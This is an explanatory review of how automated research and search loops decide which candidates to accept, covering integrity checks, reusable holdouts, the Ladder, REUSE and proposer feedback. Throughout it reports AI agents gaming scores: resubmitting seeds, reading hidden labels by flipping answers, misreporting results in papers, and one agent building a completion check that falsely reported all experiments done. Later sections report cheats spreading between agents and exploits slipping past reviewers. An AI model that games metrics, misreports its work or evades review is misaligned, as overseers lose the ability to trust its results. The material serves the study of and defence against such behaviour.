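In the worked example, 30% of the candidates that have passed only the metric test are real. If nothing else distinguishes them, accepting them makes sense only if a false accept is less than about 0.4 times as harmful as a false reject. This limit rises to 0.8 times after the integrity check and about 4.3 times after the rerun.

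Whether another test is worthwhile also depends on how harmful false accepts are relative to false rejects. The rerun removes about 41 bad candidates and 7.6 real improvements, so, ignoring the computing it requires, it is worth doing if a false accept is more than about 0.2 times as harmful as a false reject. A second rerun would remove only 2 more bad candidates and 6 more real improvements, so it would be worthwhile only if a false accept were at least three times as harmful.

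The harm from a false accept and the harm from a false reject are both hard to estimate, and the probability *q* varies between candidates that pass the same tests. A very large gain is less likely to be luck but more likely to be an exploit. An operator who has investigated enough past acceptances can estimate *q* separately for small and large gains, but the estimates need updating as the search continues. In the later stage of the example, only 46% of the accepted candidates are real, so the loop should accept candidates only if a false accept does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a false reject. Most of the errors at that stage are exploits, so a check that stopped 99% of exploits would raise the real share to 69% and the limit on relative harm to 2.2 times.

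## Two-part rules compared with selection by score alone

The case for a two-part rule is that it leads to better accepted results than taking the highest score, and that a stricter check improves them further. This is true only if bad candidates sometimes score highest, the check detects them, and a good candidate is available to replace them.

When a loop keeps one candidate from a pool, a check changes the outcome only if it rejects the top scorer. Its effect on quality is therefore

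average change = share of decisions in which the check rejects the top scorer × (quality of the replacement − quality of the rejected top scorer)

When the integrity check rejects the top scorer, the loop keeps either the next-best candidate that passes or the incumbent. If the check rejects one top scorer in ten and the replacements are 5 points better on average, accepted results improve by an average of 0.5 points. A check that rejects many poor candidates but never the top scorer has no effect on what the loop keeps.

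### A regional loss hidden by the average

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a run in which the wrong candidate had the highest score. An agent had to improve the part of a vegetation model that predicts how much land burns, by finding one formula for the whole world with inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant growth. The rules barred it from naming regions, using latitude or longitude, adding outside data or fitting the target directly.

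The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. An obvious fix is to add a term that lowers predicted burning, but the same term can spoil the predictions for boreal forest, the cold northern forest, which does burn. The agent produced a stronger and a gentler version of such a formula:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Demoted |
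| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The 0.0007 difference in overall score is within the noise. The stronger formula lost about 0.10 in one boreal region and 0.07 in another, while the gentler one lost less than 0.01 in each.

An average can hide a loss by spreading it over many regions or by offsetting it with gains elsewhere. If the overall score were a plain average of 14 regions, losses of 0.10 and 0.07 in two of them would lower it by about 0.012, much more than the gap between the candidates. The score would stay level only if the other 12 regions gained an average of about 0.014. Offsetting gains probably hid most of the damage here. If so, more test data would only have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading average.

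A monitoring program outside the agent made the final decision with advice from a judge, which was a separate session of the same model, GPT-5.5. For each serious candidate, the run had to record where the formula helped and where it harmed, which permitted inputs distinguished the two, and the result of a small test of that explanation. This audit gives each candidate one of five roles:

- A score winner has the highest overall score but fails the regional test, as the stronger formula did.
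- A defended candidate holds up on both, as the gentler formula did.
- A tradeoff repairs one part of the problem and damages another.
- An informative failure does not work but rules out a direction for the search.
- A rejected shortcut gets its result in an unacceptable way, such as with a lookup table of locations.

A yes-or-no check would discard both tradeoffs and informative failures, even though the proposer could learn different things from each about what to try next.

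The stronger formula's score was genuine, so the regional test worked as a guardrail and did not expose an exploit. A fixed rule that rejected any loss above 0.02 in a protected region would have made the same choice without a judge. A two-part rule with a realistic minimum gain would have rejected both formulas, because neither beat the baseline's overall score by more than 0.006, which Srinivasan and Paragiri consider too little to count as an improvement.

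The monitor could also restart an agent that had stopped too early. In one run it forced another round of search, which ended with the baseline still in place. The agent still stopped after one shallow pass when a paragraph was added to its instructions suggesting that it borrow mechanisms from other fields.

The clearest evidence comes from a single run, and Srinivasan and Paragiri leave open how often such a monitor changes the outcome. It is also unclear whether the separate judge or the regional scores made the difference. An agent without the monitor worsened results in the boreal regions even though its instructions required regional checks, which is weak evidence that the separate judge mattered.

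### Stricter checks on the same candidates

In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether stricter checks lead to better results. They fixed their prediction and analysis before collecting the main data. One task was to write rules for scheduling jobs, using real production orders. The other was to write rules for deciding how much of a vehicle's computing work to send to roadside units, using Beijing taxi routes.

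Each task had 100 matched pairs. In each pair, a language model wrote 20 rules with feedback from the standard check, and a random generator produced another 20. Three levels of check then examined the same rules:

| Level | Scheduling | Offloading to roadside units |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The rule runs | No task misses its deadline |
| Standard | The schedule is also feasible | The rule also respects safety, energy and capacity limits |
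| Strict | The rule's weights are also not degenerate | The rule also passes when every task has the worst connection in the data |

At each level, the experiment kept the passing rule with the best training score from each source and scored it once on held-out data. The candidates were the same at every level, so any difference in the results came from the check.

Chen and colleagues first confirmed that the levels differed by running them on a separate set of artificial rules. In scheduling, the three levels rejected 0, 2 and 13 of 119 rules. In offloading, they rejected 108, 110 and 112 of 310, so they barely differed.

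The prediction was that the language model's advantage over the random generator would grow at each level. It failed in both tasks:

| Task | Advantage, weak check | Advantage, standard check | Advantage, strict check | p-value for an increase from weak to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.38 | 0.11 |
| Offloading | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 | 0.9994 |

The two tasks use different units. In offloading, the advantage shrank by 0.040 between the weak and strict levels, and this drop was statistically significant in a test added later (p = 0.0013). In scheduling, the experiment could reliably detect only an increase of about 0.26 or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

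An acceptance rule depends on the quality of the accepted rules themselves, which can change differently from the advantage over random rules. The pairs in which the strict check changed the choice show the effect on quality:

| Task | Pairs with a different choice | Strict choice was better | Average change in those pairs | Average change over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 14 | 10 | +0.714 | +0.10 |
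| Offloading | 23 | 1 | −0.066 | −0.016 |

If the strict and standard choices in scheduling were equally good, 10 or more wins in 14 would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The scheduling result is therefore encouraging but uncertain, while the offloading result clearly goes against the strict check. In offloading, the advantage over random rules also fell more than the quality of the accepted rules did, which suggests the strict check improved the choice among the random rules.

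The standard check made almost no difference, leading to the same choice as the weak check in all 100 scheduling pairs and in 99 of the 100 offloading pairs. In scheduling, an infeasible rule receives a score of minus one billion, so it could rank first only if all 20 rules were infeasible, which never happened. In offloading, the standard check rejected only two more of the 310 artificial rules than the weak check did.

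Chen and colleagues also explain the result by saying that the rules from one session tended to be either all feasible or all infeasible, so an intermediate check could rarely separate feasible rules from infeasible ones. In one offloading session, however, 5 of the 20 rules passed the standard check and the other 15 did not.

That session also shows that a strict check can do harm. The best of the five passing rules would have scored 0.524 on held-out data, but the strict check rejected it and one other because both failed when every task had the worst connection at the same time. The experiment then promoted the second-best rule, which broke a limit on the held-out data and scored 0.

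The strict check simulated conditions that were much harsher than those in the held-out data, where vehicles used only 4% of the roadside units' capacity. In a later analysis, Chen and colleagues took the rules that the language model's first 50 sessions had produced and scored them on new data with heavier loads:

| Capacity in use | Effect of the strict check on quality |
|---|---|
| 4% | −0.033 |
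| 12% | +0.015 to +0.027 |
| 22–23% | +0.067 |
| 26–27% | about +0.035 |

Applying the same check to the same rules was harmful under light loads and helpful under heavier ones. This analysis was not planned in advance. The number of tasks per vehicle also changed with the load, so load may not be the only cause of the difference.

In scheduling, choosing from a combined pool of the language model's and the random generator's rules improved the result by 1.52 (p = 0.0002), about 15 times the average benefit of the strict check. In offloading, the combined pool had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues credit the mix of sources, but the combined pool also had 40 rules instead of 20. They did not test 40 rules from the language model alone, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra rules.

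The language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has only half a billion parameters, and a check might matter more or less with a stronger proposer. The checks tested feasibility and robustness, not whether a score was honestly obtained. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on defence against exploits, where rejecting the top scorer has a larger benefit because it may be worthless.

### When the score alone is enough

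Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, provide a more direct comparison with selection by score alone. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, an answer succeeded only if it was correct and in the required format. One trained model scored correctness and another scored format. The table shows how often the answer chosen from 16 attempts succeeded:

| Proposer | Attempts in the required format | Chosen by correctness score alone | Chosen by both scores |
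|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 42% | 57.6% | 73.4% |
| After further training | 98% | 67.0% | 67.3% |

The format score added 16 percentage points when most attempts had the wrong format and almost nothing when nearly all had the right one. The selector summed the two scores instead of rejecting every attempt with the wrong format, but such a rule would also have rejected few attempts after training.

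In another task, a language model designed engine parts that had to be manufacturable and close to a target weight. Cieślak and Łubiński measured how much of the possible benefit from choosing among 16 designs each selector achieved:

share of the benefit = (success of the chosen design − success of a random design) / (success of a perfect choice − success of a random design)

A perfect choice succeeds whenever at least one of the 16 designs does. If a random design succeeds 10% of the time, a perfect choice 50% and the selector 30%, the selector achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice.

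A gated selector first removed designs unlikely to be manufacturable, then chose the one closest to the target weight. It achieved 90% to 94%. A single judge trained to predict overall success achieved only 49% to 60%, although its AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.974. The comparison does not prove that separate checks are always better, because the weight model estimated how far each design was from its target, which is more informative than the yes-or-no labels the single judge learned from.

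Selecting designs by the simple sum of their manufacturability and weight scores achieved about 10%. Nearly all designs were manufacturable by then, but their manufacturability scores still varied widely, so the sum usually picked the design with the highest manufacturability score regardless of its weight. With a very small coefficient on manufacturability, tuned on separate data, the sum achieved 88%. The gate's main advantage over a weighted sum was therefore that it didn't require finding the right coefficient.

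The choice of rule also affects a proposer that learns from the selected results. Cieślak and Łubiński trained copies of one model on 4,000 pairs of designs, using different rules to decide which design in each pair was better. They then evaluated all the copies with the same gated selector. Copies trained on pairs ranked by weight alone succeeded on 51.9% of requests, compared with 75.8% for those trained on gated pairs. A weighted sum reached 77.0%, so a veto was not essential, but ignoring manufacturability greatly reduced the success rate.

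### A good check can look bad

Cieślak and Łubiński show that how well a check predicts whether recent candidates succeed overall can get worse even when the check does not. This measure can therefore mislead an operator who is trying to improve the check.

Suppose success requires manufacturability and the right weight, and the check looks only at manufacturability. Let *q* be the share of failed designs that are manufacturable but have the wrong weight. The check's AUROC for overall success is

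(1 − *q*) · *A*₁ + *q* · *A*₂

*A*₁ measures how well the check ranks successful designs above unmanufacturable ones, and *A*₂ measures how well it ranks successful designs above manufacturable ones of the wrong weight. A perfect manufacturability check has an *A*₁ of 1, but it gives every manufacturable design the same score, so its *A*₂ is 0.5, the same as guessing. Its overall AUROC is therefore 1 − *q*/2.

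As the proposer learns to make manufacturable designs, *q* rises and even a perfect check's overall AUROC falls toward 0.5, the value for random guessing. In the engine task, training raised the share of manufacturable designs from 26% to 87%, and the check's overall AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. When Cieślak and Łubiński tested designs from similar trained models directly for manufacturability, the check's AUROC was still 0.94 to 0.99.

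The overall measure can even rank a worse check above a better one. In one set of designs, *q* was 0.97. A perfect manufacturability check had an overall AUROC of 0.515, while an imperfect one had 0.532 because its scores also contained a little information about weight. The imperfect check comes out ahead whenever

*q* > loss in *A*₁ / (loss in *A*₁ + gain in *A*₂)

Its *A*₁ was 0.034 lower and its *A*₂ was 0.019 higher, so this happens once *q* exceeds 0.64.

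Retraining a check because of this measure can damage it. In a third task, language models wrote programs that detect heartbeats in medical recordings, and each program had to stay within limits on memory and processing. Cieślak and Łubiński calculated what would happen if an operator retrained the limit check whenever its overall AUROC fell by 0.05 or more. This rule called for retraining in all four test settings, although the check was still perfect at its own job. The averages were:

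| | Check left alone | Check retrained on recent overall success |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting broken limits | 1.000 | 0.719 |
| Chosen programs that broke a limit | 14.8% | 17.9% |
| Chosen programs that succeeded overall | 53.0% | 49.1% |

Most of the 14.8% was unavoidable because some sets of 16 contained no program within the limits. Adding older programs, including ones that broke the limits, prevented the damage. Correctly labelling whether recent programs met the limits did not always prevent it, because the recent data contained few violations to learn from.

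An integrity check faces the same problem when exploits become rare. Recent results are then mostly honest, and even a perfect exploit detector cannot tell the honest successes from the honest failures. The operator should therefore test the check on a permanent collection of known exploits and honest results. These experiments did not include exploits, but the formula applies to any result that must meet two conditions.

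### How often AI-written research fails an integrity check

A check can improve results only if there are bad ones to reject, and some kinds of research output contain many. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, nine AI agents each wrote a paper on each of 15 open scientific problems. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own work and set the conditions for success. GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 papers four times.

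The judge found integrity defects in 114 papers. The other 21 were honest, but none of them was also complete and up to the scientist's standard. A paper could have several defects:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper did not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
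| The agent presented hard-coded results as computed ones | 2 |

All 21 honest papers came from three agents: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. A paper failed if it broke even one integrity criterion. If papers had needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 would have passed.

The number of papers that pass also depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22.

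Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced numerical claims in 18 papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of these, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a baseline method, or was a single run's result that the paper described as an average. After adjusting for how they sampled the claims, they estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are of this kind.

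The figure of 114 out of 135 is therefore a poor estimate of how many candidates in a search loop are invalid. If a loop recomputes the primary metric with a trusted evaluator, a wrong number in the agent's paper does not change the score. Such errors matter more when the loop keeps the paper or builds later experiments on its claims.

The study also did not test whether dishonest papers tend to get the highest scores. The agents with the best integrity results tended to do better on the scientific criteria too. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of the others, compared with 54% and 44% for GLM-5.3. Choosing papers by scientific score might therefore have favoured honest ones.

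The agents' own checks were a poor substitute for an independent one. When Lee and colleagues examined 64 runs by hand, they found the agents had been too lenient with their own work in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a completion check from the same schedule. The check reported that all 41 experiments were finished.

An independent check can also be too strict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number only if the surrounding text matches the right entry in the agent's result files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But it certified only about a third of all correctly sourced numbers, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were also correctly sourced. A rule that rejected every uncertified number would discard mostly good claims, so uncertified numbers need further review.

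### When the second condition helps

A second condition helps when bad candidates often have the highest score and the check uses information that the score leaves out. The format score on GSM8K helped in this way before the model learned the format, as did the regional scores in the fire model. A second condition should be especially useful against successful exploits, because they nearly always rank high. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the integrity check raised the share of real improvements from 30% to 44%. However, that benefit is calculated, because none of these studies ran a search loop with and without an integrity check while the proposer was exploiting the score.

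The integrity check doesn't change which candidate is selected when the top scorer would have passed it anyway. This may happen because the score already penalizes the fault, as in the scheduling task, or because the proposer rarely produces it, as on GSM8K after training. The check may still be worth keeping if it takes little effort to run, since the fault can return with a new proposer or task.

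A two-part rule does harm when the top-scoring candidates it rejects are better than their replacements, as with the strict offloading check under light loads. Stricter statistical tests carry the same risk, although TRUST accepted far fewer candidates than greedy acceptance and still finished slightly ahead on average.

An operator can find out which case applies by recording what the loop would keep with and without the check, then examining only the decisions that differ. In offloading, that would have meant comparing 23 pairs of rules on held-out data, and in 22 of them the strict choice was no better. For an integrity check, someone also has to inspect the top-scoring candidates that the check rejected, because an exploit can score just as well on held-out data.

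## Repeated attempts, reused tests and feedback to the proposer

The error rate of an acceptance rule normally applies to a single candidate chosen without knowledge of the test. But the proposer in a search loop gets feedback on each candidate and then tries again. It can resubmit nearly the same candidate until a version scores well by luck, or build new candidates from what earlier scores revealed about the test items. If the loop explains its rejections, the proposer can also learn how the check works.

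### Resubmitting until a score is lucky

An agent that submits the same training code with many random seeds can cause the winner's curse on purpose. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score is too high by an average of 1.5 points with 10 seeds, 2.5 points with 100, and 3.2 points with 1,000.

In one recent run, Claude agents had to teach a model sets of made-up concepts, and the system scored each submission on held-out data. One agent decided the held-out score was mostly noise, then submitted more than ten nearly identical configurations in a row to exploit that noise. The run's best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge at first thought all the agents had stayed on task.

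An integrity check has the same weakness if its verdicts vary. If a language-model judge misses an exploit 10% of the time, independently on each reading, an agent that submits the exploit ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Storing each verdict and reusing it for identical submissions prevents this, but a trivial edit makes the submission count as new. The operator therefore also has to count every attempt in the error budget, or confirm the winner with fresh seeds and items.

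### Learning the test from its scores

An exact score can reveal the correct answers to individual items. On a test with 4,000 yes-or-no items, changing one submitted answer moves the accuracy by 0.025 percentage points, and the direction of the change shows which answer is correct.

A proposer can also overfit to the test without trying to, just by keeping what scores well. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 random attributes and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in a training set and a holdout set, each with 10,000 examples. A classifier that combined 500 of these attributes was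 right on more than 63% of the holdout set.

By chance, each of these attributes had a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, which is useless on its own. But a classifier that combines *k* such attributes, each with a correlation of *c*, has an accuracy on those labels of about

Φ(*c* · √*k*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *c* at 0.015 and *k* at 500, this gives 63%. The analyst checked each attribute on the holdout set only once, so a ban on resubmission would not have helped.

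### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

Both problems appeared in a system that Anthropic described in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The primary metric was

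performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with true labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with true labels, a method that brings the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox but shared findings and code with the others. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

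The sandboxes contained no true labels. The agents sent their predictions to a remote evaluator, which returned the score, and they could do this as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. They observed several kinds of gaming:

- Agents tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and in an extreme case used it to train the next generation of models.
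- Agents picked the five test items they were least sure of, changed one answer at a time, and read the correct labels from the changes in score.
- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so it could label solutions without the weak teacher.
- On programming problems, agents ran the solutions against tests they had written, which also bypassed the teacher.

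None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and the agents found new ones after each patch.

Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of search. Under any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and kept gaming in the same ways, partly because gaming can work with few attempts. Reading five labels takes only about five submissions beyond the original one. Trying 100 seeds instead of 1,000 reduces the amount luck is expected to add to the best score by less than a quarter, and even trying 10 only halves it.

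The main result was probably not just luck or leaked labels. Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the search because it was the hardest to game, and the best method also worked on the mathematics and programming datasets after some tuning. However, another top method gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

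In Anthropic's August 2026 system, rerunning a method for a better score was still the most common form of cheating that the monitor found.

### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions faced this problem long before research agents did, because entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

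Suppose the best reported accuracy is 70% and the step is 1 point. If a submission scores 70.6%, the leaderboard reports 70%. If it scores 71.4%, the leaderboard reports 71%, because it also rounds to the nearest step. Changing one answer out of 4,000 will therefore almost never change the reported score.

The guarantee holds because, with a step of 1 point, the reported score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Every other answer repeats the previous score. This limits the number of possible sequences of answers, and therefore the number of different submissions those answers could lead a participant to make. The test set only has to be large enough to score all of these submissions accurately.

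With an ordinary leaderboard, the possible bias grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can make it 10 times as large. With the Ladder, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the error bound by at most about a quarter. However, halving the Ladder's bound takes roughly eight times as much data, compared with four times for a single fixed candidate.

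Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. In their attack, a participant submits random guesses for 4,000 hidden labels, keeps the guesses that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote. By the same formula as before, 700 guesses would give an apparent accuracy of about 59% on an ordinary leaderboard. The bias stayed small on the Ladder, where the participant can only tell which guesses set a new record, about seven out of 700 random guesses.

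They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions. The top of the ranking barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants but not that it helps.

The Ladder guarantees that the reported best score is close to the true score, but not that each new best is a real improvement. With a step size of one standard error, about 16% of candidates that are only as good as the current best will still pass, even on fresh data. The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share their findings, as Anthropic's did, should therefore share one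 ladder.

### The reusable holdout

The method of Dwork and colleagues, called Thresholdout, gives the analyst free use of a training set and answers questions about the holdout set indirectly. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, it works as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
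4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, an analyst whose classifier scores 82% in training and 80% on the holdout set receives the answer 82%. If the classifier scores only 74% on the holdout set, the answer is about 74% and the budget shrinks. The threshold also varies randomly, so the analyst cannot find its exact value by making small changes.

The noise ensures that no single test item has much effect on any answer, a property known as differential privacy. This keeps an analyst from detecting the effect of individual items and tailoring a classifier to them. Questions that stay below the threshold do not count toward the method's limit, so it can answer a very large number of them as long as few reveal overfitting.

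In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. When 20 of the attributes carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. But these runs used much less noise than the proof requires. The published formula requires about 1.4 million holdout items to guarantee 100 answers to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one.

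### REUSE: counting the possible histories

The Ladder and Thresholdout protect estimates of performance. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a rule for deciding whether to accept a change. REUSE uses the same test set for the whole run and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the proposer. Under this rule, the probability that every accepted change is a real improvement is at least 95%.

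The proposer still learns something from each decision, so its later candidates depend on the test set, but only through the history of decisions. If the proposer's random choices and other data are fixed, each possible history leads to one particular set of candidates. An operator could in principle list all these candidates before looking at the test set, and an ordinary significance test would be valid for each. REUSE divides its error budget among all the candidates on this list.

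After *t* − 1 rounds with *p* acceptances and *K* candidates per round, the number of possible histories is

C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*ᵖ

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which rounds ended in an acceptance. In round *t*, each candidate gets the error level

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) · (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) · C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

Here α is the total error allowed. The first two factors in the denominator divide α across rounds and acceptances, and the last factor has one extra *K* because any of the current candidates could win. The acceptance test, a form of McNemar's test, uses half of δ. The other half is for a cautious estimate of the gain, which the proposer never sees.

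The table shows what this requires when each round has one candidate, α is 5%, and the versions differ on 10% of the items. Gains are approximate and given in points.

| Round | Earlier acceptances | Possible histories | Error level | Gain needed, 2,000 items | Gain needed, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 80 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 4,400 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 84 | 1 in 3.7 million | 4.0 | 1.8 |
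| 100 | 3 | 156,849 | 1 in 630 billion | 5.3 | 2.4 |

The required gain only slightly more than doubles, even though the error level becomes far smaller. Each acceptance makes the next one easier in TRUST, which limits the share of false accepts, but harder in REUSE, because there it multiplies the number of histories the budget has to cover.

The guarantee fails if information about the test set reaches the proposer in any other way. Like the other statistical rules, REUSE cannot detect exploits, so it needs a separate integrity check.

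Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop in which a 7-billion-parameter model adjusted a program that predicts forest types from terrain data. They did 30 runs for each test size, each with 200 rounds of up to eight proposals. They counted an acceptance as false if the accepted proposal did not improve accuracy on 50,000 held-out examples.

| Rule | Held-out gain, 2,000 items | Accepted per run | False accepts, all runs | Held-out gain, 10,000 items | Accepted per run | False accepts, all runs |
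|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| McNemar's test, 5% divided among all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE made no false accepts and matched the gain from greedy acceptance. With 2,000 items, about 19% of greedy acceptances were false, but they did not visibly harm the final result. McNemar's test with a divided error level also made no false accepts, although it does not account for the dependence between the candidates and the test. The experiment therefore does not show that counting histories was necessary in this task.

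The methods compared also differ in how they search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance rule. The proposer in REUSE got detailed feedback from 20,000 separate development examples, including error rates for 14 groups of them. The loop improved a draft on that data and used the protected test only when the draft looked clearly better. In a smaller set of runs with 2,000 items, it used the test about four times per run. A variant that used the test in every round also made no false accepts, but it accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000.

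In another experiment, Sun and colleagues weakened the development screening so that more bad drafts reached the test. REUSE rejected all nine drafts that were no better than the incumbent. Without the test, the loop made six false accepts in ten runs, but its final results did not differ significantly from those with the test.

Such sparse feedback may succeed because good strategies are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied research agents that learned only whether each model beat the best so far. In a separate test, a fresh agent tried to reproduce a result from the training data and a very short description. It could not do so when the researchers had deliberately caused overfitting. They conclude that successful strategies tend to have short descriptions, which would explain why reused benchmarks cause less overfitting than theory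 allows. An operator could use the same test on a suspicious gain.

### What to tell a rejected proposer

Withholding all feedback would be safest for the test but would hinder an honest proposer. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two models on 50 text-based games, with up to four model calls per game. Feedback that gave the location of an error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised the models' success rates by 44 and 42 percentage points over raw error messages. Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, and the location and value alone helped little.

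How much it helps to tell a proposer why it failed also depends on what it can work out for itself. *Seq@K* (2026) compared five attempts with pass-or-fail feedback to five independent attempts. On two programming benchmarks, the feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success by 17 to 26 points, because it could run its code and reason about the failure. Two weaker models gained at most 3.3 points. On a benchmark graded with a detailed rubric, pass-or-fail feedback helped six models by an average of only 1 point, while critiques written with access to the rubric led to many more repaired faults.

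The same information can help a proposer get an exploit accepted. In an adversarial study, *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), exploits passed review about twice as often when agents received the review decision, reasons and history as when they received only a rejection. Because the agents received all three together, the effect of the reasons alone is unknown.

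These findings leave room for partial feedback. The most useful part of Ray and Goyal's feedback was a list of what the rules allowed, and an operator can publish such a list before the search starts without revealing how the check detects violations. Errors on development data are safe to explain in full because that data plays no part in the acceptance decision. When a candidate fails the integrity check, the loop can tell the proposer which rule it broke and show the evidence only to a human reviewer. This will sometimes leave an honest proposer unsure what to fix, so the reviewer needs a way to overturn false alarms. Nobody has tested this approach with both honest and adversarial proposers.

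### How an accepted cheat spreads

When agents share their work, an acceptance is also feedback to every agent that sees it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were told to report a task they could not complete and not to write code to fit particular tests.

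Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats cheated too.

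After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%.

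Honest agents could never pass the faulty test, so the incentive to cheat was stronger than in a loop where real improvements are possible. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. That study also found that small models could pass the behaviour on to stronger ones, and that exploits could survive the step that combines several agents' candidates.

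Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheating attempts from the shared record might also help, but this is untested.

Calculations that treat the share of exploits as fixed can therefore be too optimistic. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 candidates were exploits, and 81% of the accepted candidates were real improvements. Suppose one accepted exploit led the other agents to submit 150 more exploits in place of honest failures, for a total of 200. The same three tests would then accept 20 exploits instead of 5, and the share of real improvements among accepted candidates would fall to 58%.
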